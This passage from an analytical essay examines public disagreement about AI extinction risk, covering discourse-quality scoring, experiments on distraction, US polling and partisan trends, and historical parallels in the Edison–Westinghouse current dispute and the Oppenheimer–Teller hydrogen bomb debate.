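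A researcher who gives a 5% or 10% chance of extinction doesn't fit comfortably in either camp. She thinks the danger is hundreds of times greater than LeCun does, but still thinks humanity will very likely survive. She would agree with little in an argument between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, although on these figures her view is much closer to the middle of the field than either of theirs.

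## What the dispute does to public understanding

The experts in the adversarial collaboration had eight weeks, shared reading and moderators. Most other people learn about AI risk from headlines, short posts and clips of executives criticising each other. If the executives' quarrels damage public understanding, the damage should appear in the quality of the arguments people hear or in what they come to believe.

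### Scoring a public statement

Researchers who study public debate mostly agree on what good discussion requires. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) lists thoughtful analysis, open-mindedness, mutual respect and a willingness to change one's mind. Steenbergen and colleagues turned requirements like these into the Discourse Quality Index in 2003. They designed it for speeches in parliament, and researchers now use it widely.

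Coders score each speech that makes a demand. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a version of this method with seven scores. Two measure how well speakers justify a demand and whose interests they appeal to. Three measure respect for groups of people, other people's demands and counterarguments. The last two measure attempts to build consensus and engagement in the conversation.

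*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses a shorter version that is easier to try out. It has a single score for respect and adds one for reciprocity, which means responding to a specific point someone else made. On the justification scale, 0 means no reason and 3 means at least two complete reasons.

A 2023 statement ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while Andreessen claimed that slowing AI down is "a form of murder". The scores below are one reader's judgement.

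| What is scored | Extinction statement | Andreessen's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justification (0 to 3) | 0 | 2 |
| Appeal to the common good (0 to 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Respect (0 to 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Reciprocity (0 or 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

The extinction statement gives no reason to think AI could kill everyone. A generous coder might count the comparison with nuclear war as half a reason, which would make the totals equal. Andreessen gives a complete reason, that AI could prevent deaths and so delaying it would lead to more of them. But he scores 0 for respect because he accuses his opponents of something close to murder. Neither statement answers the other side's main objection, so both score 0 for reciprocity.

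The more insulting statement gets the higher total because it contains an argument. The comparison is a bit unfair to the signatories, who agreed to one sentence and have explained themselves at length elsewhere. The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show that the signatories' statement lacks a reason and the other lacks basic courtesy.

Justification is also the hardest part to score consistently. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, AI models scored 35 debates that another model had generated. The study measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two independent judges reached 0.71 on reciprocity and 0.66 on respect, but only 0.27 on justification. Human coders may do better, but a one-point difference in justification between two short statements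 shouldn't carry much weight.

The same judges scored monologues at least as high as debates on justification, the common good and respect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects more generally that the index measures how speakers talk, not whether they reason together. The index also doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so Andreessen would get the same 2 for his reason whether or not faster AI saves lives.

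### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

People who put AI's present harms first have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from those harms, and a *Nature* editorial made the same argument in 2023. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

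Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts came from real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

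The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. The second column gives results from the first experiment that used each measure, and the third gives results from the June experiment.

| Rating | First test | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
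| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about 7% of the scale. If the distraction argument were right, the other three rows should be negative. Five of the six figures are positive, though only the +0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

The exception is the −0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. On its own it would be decent evidence for distraction, since people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. But it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, though a smaller distraction effect remains possible.

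In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

But the experiments measured concern, while the people who make the distraction argument are mostly worried about attention. Respondents can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but front-page space is limited, so an editor who puts extinction there has to move another story inside. Hoes and Gilardi would have needed to study newspapers or parliaments to find out whether warnings about extinction displace discussion of other dangers. Participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public has been reading such headlines for years.

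A more important limit here is that nobody in the experiments read about the quarrel itself, such as Altman calling Anthropic dishonest or Huang ridiculing Amodei. The headlines carried warnings, so the results concern the doom camp's message and not the fight over it.

### When experts attack each other

Most research on how audiences react to such disputes is about other subjects. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared studies of several ways people learn that science is uncertain. Reports of conflict between experts usually had bad effects, such as lower trust, while error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm and sometimes helped. If the same is true of AI, Amodei does less harm by giving a probability of disaster than by calling Altman a liar.

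Cappella and Jamieson studied a related problem in American politics for their 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism*. They gave people news about a Philadelphia mayoral election and health care reform. Some versions explained the issues, and others explained the politicians' tactics and who was winning. People who got the tactical version became more cynical. Much of the coverage of Amodei and Altman resembles the tactical version, focusing on the failed handshake in New Delhi and who would list shares first. It could well have a similar effect, although few people expect to rely on a chief executive the way voters expect to rely on politicians.

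Attacking someone's motives also seems to persuade people. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which participants read scientific claims, each followed by an attack on the evidence, the scientist or both. Attacks on the scientist lowered belief in the claim about as much as attacks on the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest was about as damaging as alleged fraud. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, he didn't dispute anything Clark had observed about AI models. The study suggests that the accusation alone could have made many readers doubt those observations.

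People can also give a speaker's interest too little weight. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers disclosed this, people discounted their advice, but not by enough, and the advisers exaggerated more than those who had not disclosed it. An opponent's accusation may work differently from an admission, because it implies that the speaker was hiding something. In both studies, people had trouble working out how much an interest should count.

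The nearest equivalent on AI is the Harvard event on existential risk, which was a moderated conversation rather than a fight. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, and none lowered it. The audience as a whole became more confident in its views, including people whose estimates hadn't changed. Nothing suggests that they left confused or cynical. But the audience was self-selected, and a polite discussion is weak evidence of how insults affect people.

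### Who gets quoted

People from industry featured heavily in AI news well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

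The tone of coverage may have changed since then. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines from 2023 as evidence that alarmist coverage often raises existential themes. The executives who announce AI products are often the ones who warn about AI, so journalists can rely on the same few people for both kinds of story. Their prominence helps explain why disputes among a handful of founders reach people who will never use their products.

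These counts cover sources, topics and tone, but not how often reporters present AI news as a fight. Specialists interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the stories people hear about AI were too extreme, and they blamed popular culture for polarised views of the technology. This was their opinion, and the interviewers didn't measure the coverage.

### Is the public split too?

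Many Americans are worried about AI, many have mixed feelings and very few are enthusiastic, so the public isn't split into two large opposing camps as the industry is. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all of which used random samples. Every one found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally both, and only 9% were more excited. In another, by Ipsos, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

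Most Americans also want AI companies to slow down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Amodei had taken a similar position days earlier, but 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

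People who fear for their jobs or object to a nearby data centre have enough reason to distrust the companies, even if they have never heard of the feuds. The studies of expert conflict make it plausible that the feuds also contribute to that distrust.

The public was less divided than the executives over regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

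Public concern about AI doesn't necessarily amount to agreement with the doom camp. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the question asked about a threat that AI "could potentially" pose, and someone can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the doom camp's main fear.

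People who think extinction is likely don't necessarily treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" may be too harsh, because a voter who struggles to pay the rent can fear extinction and still name two other issues. Some respondents may also have agreed with a frightening statement without firmly believing it. The poll ended in early June, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may rank higher now.

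The United States is also unusual. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens of very different countries tend to favour safety over innovation, public authority over self-regulation by companies, and international rules over national ones. Much of the public therefore seems to like AI and also want rules for it, views that the two camps treat as opposites.

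### Are party lines forming?

American opinion on AI has begun to divide by party, and the direction of the divide has reversed. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The first two rows are from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the last is from Roser.

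| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

In three years, Republicans' concern about AI went from 13 points above Democrats' to 7 points below it. Republicans became less worried mostly between 2023 and 2025, a period when Trump returned to office and began supporting rapid AI development. The Washington Times (2026) also uses Trump's position to explain why the parties now differ in their views of AI companies, which they viewed about equally in 2024. This explanation is plausible because partisans often follow their leaders on subjects they haven't thought about much, but Democrats' concern had been rising since 2021, when a Democrat was president.

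Some questions produce much wider gaps between the parties. In the poll Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Pew's last survey was in June, before Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax, so the parties may have moved apart over the summer. The wider gaps may also come from the wording, since the pollsters asked different questions and one about very serious risks picks out people with strong views. Pew would have to repeat its own question to show whether opinion has shifted.

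Trust in regulators divides the parties in a more familiar way. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. For the European Union, the figures were 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans. These answers probably reflect people's opinions of Trump and Brussels more than their beliefs about AI.

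The parties still mostly agree on whether there should be more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think the government has done too little. Fortune (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 53% of Republicans and roughly 73% of Democrats wanted the government to do more. Labow found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, worker protection and innovation. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries, which divided them long before AI did.

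Republican voters' views therefore differ from those of the president they elected, and a majority of these voters are closer to Amodei than to Huang on the pace of AI development. That could change if party leaders keep taking opposite sides, as Trump and Sanders did in September. At the end of that month, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

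## Edison and Westinghouse, 1886 to 1893: safety warnings between commercial rivals

Long before AI, rival companies in America argued publicly over whether a new technology would kill people. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, warned that the alternating current sold by George Westinghouse was deadly. Westinghouse answered that Edison's side was only protecting its business. Both men had a good deal of evidence for their claims.

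### Why high voltage was cheap and dangerous

Direct current flows in one direction. Alternating current reverses many times a second, which allows a transformer to raise or lower its voltage, roughly the pressure that pushes it along. Engineers in the 1880s had no practical way to change the voltage of direct current, so Edison's stations sent out electricity at about 110 volts, low enough to use in a home.

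Sending power at low voltage takes more current, and the power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Suppose a station sends 10,000 watts along a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. At 100 volts the current is 100 amperes, and the wire loses 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts, a tenth of the total. At 1,000 volts the current is 10 amperes, and the wire loses only 10 watts. Because Edison distributed power at low voltage, he had to use thick copper wire and build a station within about a mile of every customer. Westinghouse, whose first commercial station opened in Buffalo in November 1886, could send power down the street at 1,000 volts and lower the voltage to 50 at the house.

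But 1,000 volts can kill a person who touches the wire, and in New York it was easy to touch one. Companies hung their wires overhead because poles cost much less than trenches, according to CUNY, the city's public university. Telegraph and telephone wires ran among the high-voltage circuits for arc streetlamps. If a loose wire fell across a lighting circuit with worn insulation, it could electrocute somebody several streets away. Electricians' nickname for the standard "underwriters' wire" was "undertaker's wire".

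### Harold Brown's experiments

Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, passed that nickname on to the public in a June 1888 letter to the New York Post. A boy had recently died after touching a stray telegraph wire, and two men had died soon after. Brown blamed arc-lamp circuits for most such deaths and proposed making them safer with better insulation and automatic cut-offs. He was much harsher about the alternating current used for indoor lighting, which he called "damnable". He said companies chose it to save copper and pay larger dividends. He demanded a limit of 300 volts, which would have made alternating current nearly useless over distance.

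When other engineers asked Brown for his evidence, he turned to Edison, who lent him laboratory space and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July Brown gave a dog a series of shocks in front of an audience at Columbia College. It survived direct current of up to 1,000 volts, then died from 330 volts of alternating current. Critics said the earlier shocks might have weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with alternating current alone. Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, notes that witnesses disagreed about the first dog's temperament; one journal called it mild, while the New York Herald described its "vicious eye". In December Brown killed calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory to show that alternating current could kill animals larger than a man.

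Westinghouse replied that month in a letter to the New York Post. He wrote that people generally understood Brown to be working "in the interest and pay" of the Edison company, which was losing customers. The Edison company had sold central-station equipment for 44,000 lights in a year, while Westinghouse's company had taken orders for 48,000 in October alone. Besides questioning Brown's motives, Westinghouse criticised his experiments. Brown had moistened the contacts and placed them so that the current passed through the brain and spinal cord, whereas most accidental shocks enter through a hand. Westinghouse then went much further and claimed that healthy people could withstand more than 1,000 volts without lasting harm. He declined when Brown challenged him to a duel in which Westinghouse would take alternating current and Brown direct current, at rising voltages, until one of them gave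 up.

Topsy the elephant, the most famous animal in popular accounts of the dispute, had no part in it. The owners of Luna Park on Coney Island killed her in January 1903, a decade after the dispute had ended, because they thought she was dangerous. Historians at the Thomas A. Edison Papers explain in *Did Edison really electrocute Topsy the Elephant?* that Edison neither took part in the decision nor attended. The myth that he electrocuted her probably arose because the local power company still used his name under an old licence and his film company recorded the killing.

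### Westinghouse's machines and the electric chair

New York decided in 1888 to replace hanging with electrocution, an idea that came from Alfred Southwick, a Buffalo dentist. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse*, Edison opposed capital punishment and at first declined to help Southwick, but he later recommended alternating current and named Westinghouse as the main manufacturer of the machines. Families might not want alternating current in their homes if the state used it to kill murderers.

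Westinghouse wouldn't sell generators for executions, so Brown, who had agreed to supply them, had to get them another way. In March 1889 he wrote to ask Edison to approve $5,000 for the project. He said it would help him get the state's overhead alternating-current circuits shut off and "head off investors". The Edison company provided the money. Thomson-Houston, another large electrical manufacturer, got the Westinghouse machines by giving their owners its own new machines in exchange.

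The public learned of this in August, when the New York Sun printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's office. Hughes points out that Brown helped authenticate them by offering a reward for the thief. Westinghouse had been right that Brown was working with the Edison company, but the letters were not evidence that 1,000 volts was safe.

The state executed its first prisoner in the chair, William Kemmler, on 6 August 1890. He was still breathing after the first shock, and the operators had to turn the current on again. Westinghouse said, "They could have done better with an axe." The generator's belts had slipped, and the man in charge of it estimated that it had delivered about 700 volts, half of what the doctors thought they were using.

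Later executions used more power and still took a long time. Historian Mark Essig's *Edison & the Electric Chair* describes a prisoner in 1891 whose pulse was strong after 27 seconds. In 1892 officials followed Edison's suggestion and sent the current through Charles McElvaine's hands. After about 50 seconds at 1,600 volts he was moaning, and they killed him with electrodes on his head and leg instead. Edison had written that alternating current through any living body meant "instantaneous death", which these executions disproved. McElvaine's case also supports Westinghouse's point that the current's path through the body matters.

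### John Feeks and the real danger

Street accidents did more damage to Westinghouse's claims. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working in Manhattan among telegraph wires that should have carried only low voltage. One of them had touched a high-voltage line several blocks away. The shock killed him almost at once, and his body hung burning in the wires for most of an hour while thousands of people watched.

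Eleven days later, Brown sent Edison a tally of 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, drawn mostly from newspapers and correspondence. He also listed 18 recent deaths individually, including six in New York in about five weeks. Brown had reason to count high and Westinghouse's agents to count low. When Brown publicly blamed alternating current for 30 deaths, the agents found only one that it might have caused. Even Brown clearly attributed only ten of his 18 listed deaths to alternating current. Much of the danger therefore came from any high voltage on badly kept wires, including the arc-lamp circuits that had been killing people before Westinghouse entered the business.

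Westinghouse compared five accidental electrocutions in a year with 87 deaths from streetcars and gas lighting. The comparison showed that the panic was out of proportion to the deaths so far, but few homes had electricity yet, and Edison could reasonably expect more deaths as companies put up more wires.

Two other experts make it easier to judge the warning apart from Edison's interests. Jacques-Arsène d'Arsonval, a leading French physiologist, found that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current at the same average voltage. Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor at Thomson-Houston, said the same, although his own company sold alternating-current equipment. He had delayed selling it until he had designed safety devices, and he privately called New York's wiring "simply abominable". When his managers asked him to write an article reassuring the public, he refused. Thomson had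 some interest in stricter rules because his company held patents on the safety devices, but it would still have been easier for him to say that everything was fine.

Edison's fear of alternating current also predates his rivalry with Westinghouse. In 1882, four years before Westinghouse's system existed, he told a humane society representative that an alternating-current machine "would kill instantly". He could also have made money more easily by selling the technology than by attacking it. His company had bought the American rights to a European alternating-current system in 1886, and in 1889 local Edison companies begged for something that could compete with Westinghouse. Essig concludes that the fear was genuine, though mixed with pride and anger over what Edison saw as stolen patents.

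### Edison's remedy

Three days after Feeks died, the editor of the North American Review telegraphed Edison to ask for an article and urged him to be quick because the public would soon forget the details. *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* appeared in November 1889. Edison wanted to limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts and, ideally, to ban alternating current. He said companies used high voltage only to save money on copper and land.

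He also rejected the popular proposal to bury the wires. He argued that no known insulation would hold high voltage for long, so burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, shops and homes. He compared it to trying to make a nitroglycerine factory safe by putting it underground. He described an accident on his own underground network in which crossed conductors at only 110 volts had melted iron tubing and paving stones, and asked what 2,000 volts would have done.

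Edison had a point about insulation in 1889, and Thomson agreed that none of it was very good. But Thomson concluded that cities should bury the wires, insulate them as well as possible and require safety devices. Chicago and most European cities already required buried wires, so New York could have studied how well this worked before considering a ban. Accidents killed people one or two at a time, which gave engineers a chance to learn from them and improve the system.

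The savings on copper determined who could afford electric light, though Edison treated them as mere greed. For the same power, distance and loss, the amount of copper needed falls with the square of the voltage. Brown's 300-volt limit would have required about eleven times as much copper as Westinghouse's 1,000 volts, since (1,000 ÷ 300)² is about 11. Power companies can keep high voltage out of reach in the street and lower it before it enters a house, but a limit on voltage everywhere rules this out.

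The limits would also have required no change from Edison, because his New York network never exceeded 220 volts. He was right that the current could kill. His commercial interest shows more clearly in his remedy than in his warning, because he dismissed every precaution that would have let his competitors keep selling it.

Westinghouse tried the same tactic. According to Hughes, he proposed in a later article that homes be allowed to receive only current that a transformer separated from the main lines. He presented this as fire protection. Transformers don't work with direct current, so the rule would have shut Edison's system out of every house.

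The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported that the president of New York's Board of Health agreed with Edison that the city should control the strength of the current. Brown told Edison that the Health Department had recommended a limit of 260 volts. Edison also took his case to the Virginia legislature in February 1890, where opponents of a bill to restrict alternating current pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen electrified towns and cities used his system. No ban on alternating current passed.

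New York instead enforced state laws of 1884 and 1885 that required large cities to put their wires underground. A federal court in New York had upheld those laws in April 1889. After Feeks's death the lighting companies won an injunction to protect their overhead lines, but they lost in December and the city cut the wires down. The underground conduits weren't ready, so many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter.

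### How Edison's side gave in

Edison's company ended his campaign against alternating current. In the summer of 1890 its vice president, Samuel Insull, reminded him that he had promised local managers an alternating-current system a year earlier. In 1889 Edison had agreed to build an alternating-current generator, but only so that his company could condemn it along with Westinghouse's similar machines. Now he and Kennelly designed a system to sell. That November Edison told a reporter that deaths from high-voltage alternating current would fall to "none at all", and that its wires needed strict inspection.

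A year earlier Edison had wanted a ban. Some of the worst wires had come down since then, but more importantly, his company now needed the product. Amodei and Altman similarly softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. Edison's change of tone is good evidence that business affected what he said, although his new position was also closer to the truth.

Price wars and patent suits were meanwhile costing all the large manufacturers a lot of money. In 1891 Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston had similar sales, but Edison's company made $1.4 million in profit and Thomson-Houston made nearly twice that. Financiers including J. P. Morgan merged the two in 1892 as General Electric, and Thomson-Houston's managers took most of the top jobs. Edison had opposed earlier merger plans, arguing that "no competition means no invention". His secretary said Edison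 learned of this merger only when the companies announced it.

Alternating current was also becoming more useful. At an 1891 exhibition in Frankfurt, engineers sent power more than 100 miles at 15,000 volts and ran a 100-horsepower motor with it, which disproved the old complaint that alternating current was good only for lighting. General Electric then bid $1 million to light the 1893 world's fair in Chicago and lost to Westinghouse, who bid $399,000. He lost money on the contract, but millions of visitors saw his system run 100,000 lamps, and that autumn he won the main contract for the Niagara Falls power station.

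By 1917 more than 95% of the electricity generated in the United States was alternating current, much of it at voltages far above those Edison had wanted to forbid. Utilities made it safe enough for ordinary use by burying cables in cities, improving insulation and using transformers to lower the voltage before it reached homes. Direct current remained useful for streetcars, lifts and some factories, and New York's power company did not stop supplying it until November 2007.

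## Oppenheimer and Teller, 1949 to 1954: a quarrel between weapons scientists

Unlike Edison and Westinghouse, the American scientists who argued over the hydrogen bomb from 1949 had no companies to protect, and industry had little part in their debate, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). Their dispute therefore shows more clearly what personal conflict does when commercial rivalry is mostly absent. The best-known scientists on opposing sides were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs, and Edward Teller, who had worked under him there and wanted a far more powerful weapon.

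### A bomb with no upper limit

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, in which light nuclei join together. The plan in 1949 was to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen, which takes a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Designers hoped to reach it by exploding a fission bomb, which the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) called the "match". Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so physicists saw no limit to the power of what they called the Super.

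In September 1949 an American plane picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to respond with an all-out effort to build the Super. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and none endorsed the effort.

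### Why the advisers said no

The report by the General Advisory Committee (1949) began with technical reasons against building the Super. Theory couldn't settle whether a design would work, so the only way to find out was to build and explode one. The Super would almost certainly need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, and reactors making tritium could make material for atomic bombs instead. The advisers still gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years.

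They also doubted that it would add much military strength. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys only 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, estimated that thirty atomic bombs could do as much as one Super against any realistic target, and that each Super would use the material for eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he thought the Super only two or three times cheaper for the same destruction. A ship could also carry a Super too big for any plane, which threatened America more than the Soviet Union because America had many more important port cities.

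Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, added a moral argument. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. If the Soviet Union built one anyway and attacked with it, they argued, America could retaliate with atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted America to renounce it only if the Soviet Union did too. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a Soviet test, so a pledge could work without inspectors.

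The advisers had only a weekend to deliberate, and they left some questions unanswered. Fermi and Rabi also thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, so it is unclear why a Soviet refusal should have changed America's decision. None of the eight explained why most of them had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947.

Oppenheimer changed his mind especially fast. Nine days before the report he had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and Conant's firm opposition seems to have persuaded him. He had supported the Super during the war, opposed it after Hiroshima and reluctantly accepted it in 1947. Fermi switched about as often. Because of these reversals, Galison and Bernstein reject the usual story of two unchanging camps, though Teller supported the Super throughout.

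### The case for building it

That October, Teller warned colleagues that America's situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first. He had written to Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, much as Altman would argue about AI seventy years later. He also held that scientists should find out what nature allows and leave elected governments to decide what to build, but he was himself helping to persuade members of Congress that America needed the Super.

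Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, made the fullest case to the president. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he argued that America must be as well armed as any possible enemy and that moral appeals would not sway "a government of atheists". He also corrected the commission's warning that perhaps ten Supers could dangerously pollute the atmosphere, writing that newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

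Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, answered written questions from Strauss. Smyth wrote that the Soviet Union could build a Super and might try. Asked whether America could then safely go without one, he wrote "I don't know," and asked in turn whether America could safely accept the international situation it had helped to create. The two men made the same forecast about the Soviet Union but disagreed about whether a matching bomb would make Americans safer.

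Senator Brien McMahon asked how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed morally from 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The question was awkward for advisers who had just recommended making more atomic bombs. DuBridge answered that if America's moral position was already bad, the country had no reason to make it worse.

### Truman's decision and a new design

Few people heard any of this at the time. After a senator mentioned the Super on television and the Washington Post ran a story about it in November, President Truman barred government employees and advisers from discussing it in public. Inside the government, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Secretary of State Dean Acheson listened to Oppenheimer, then asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary"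 to disarm by example.

Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He publicly promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb.

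The advisers proved right about the design they had examined. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) concluded that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the deuterium would stop burning. By November the commission's chairman was warning Congress that building a single Super might leave America with 100 or 150 fewer atomic bombs.

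Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design, which uses X-rays from the fission bomb to squeeze the hydrogen fuel to a very high density. Earlier designs had relied on heating it. Oppenheimer, who later called the idea "technically sweet", supported it at a meeting that June. The United States tested the first full-scale device in November 1952.

The new design answered the technical objection but not the moral one, since the bomb would kill just as many people. Strauss had already complained that the opponents had started with moral reasons and moved on to scientific ones. Oppenheimer's change of mind suggests that technical doubts had mattered more to him than the 1949 statement implied. But he may also have reasoned like Hans Bethe, another opponent, who joined the work because if America could build the bomb, the Soviet Union could too.

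### Teller, Strauss and the second laboratory

Teller's resentment probably began during the war, when Oppenheimer gave the Super few people and a low priority. Teller nevertheless spent most of the last year of the war working on it while nearly everyone else at Los Alamos made fission bombs. After Truman's decision, Teller had trouble recruiting physicists and blamed Oppenheimer and Conant. He had some grounds for this, because Norris Bradbury, who now ran Los Alamos, also thought Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm kept people away.

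Oppenheimer and Teller had not broken completely by late 1951, when Teller named Oppenheimer as one of three people who could take over the hydrogen bomb work. But Teller disliked how Los Alamos was running the project, and he campaigned for a second laboratory, which Oppenheimer opposed. The Atomic Energy Commission opened one at Livermore, California, in 1952, over the objections of its chairman, Gordon Dean. Like the split that produced Anthropic, the split between the two laboratories began partly as a dispute about who should lead, although the same government funded both laboratories.

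Supporters of a second laboratory considered it a necessary investment, while critics feared it would take resources from Los Alamos. A popular book later credited the new laboratory, Livermore, with the hydrogen bomb. Livermore may have been useful in later years, but it wasn't responsible for the first bombs. Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, replied in 1954 that his laboratory had developed every successful hydrogen bomb so far, and Fermi put Los Alamos's share of the work at perhaps 95%.

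Meanwhile, Oppenheimer's opponents were trying to remove him. In 1951 Strauss told Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. The following spring, several scientists urged Truman not to reappoint him to the advisory committee. Teller told the FBI that he hoped to see Oppenheimer relieved of all military work. He said Oppenheimer might resent any improvement on his own achievement, but that he saw no disloyalty in Oppenheimer's opposition. Teller feared he would have to quit if other scientists heard some of his remarks, so the FBI left them out of its reports at his request. Oppenheimer left the committee that summer when his term ran out.

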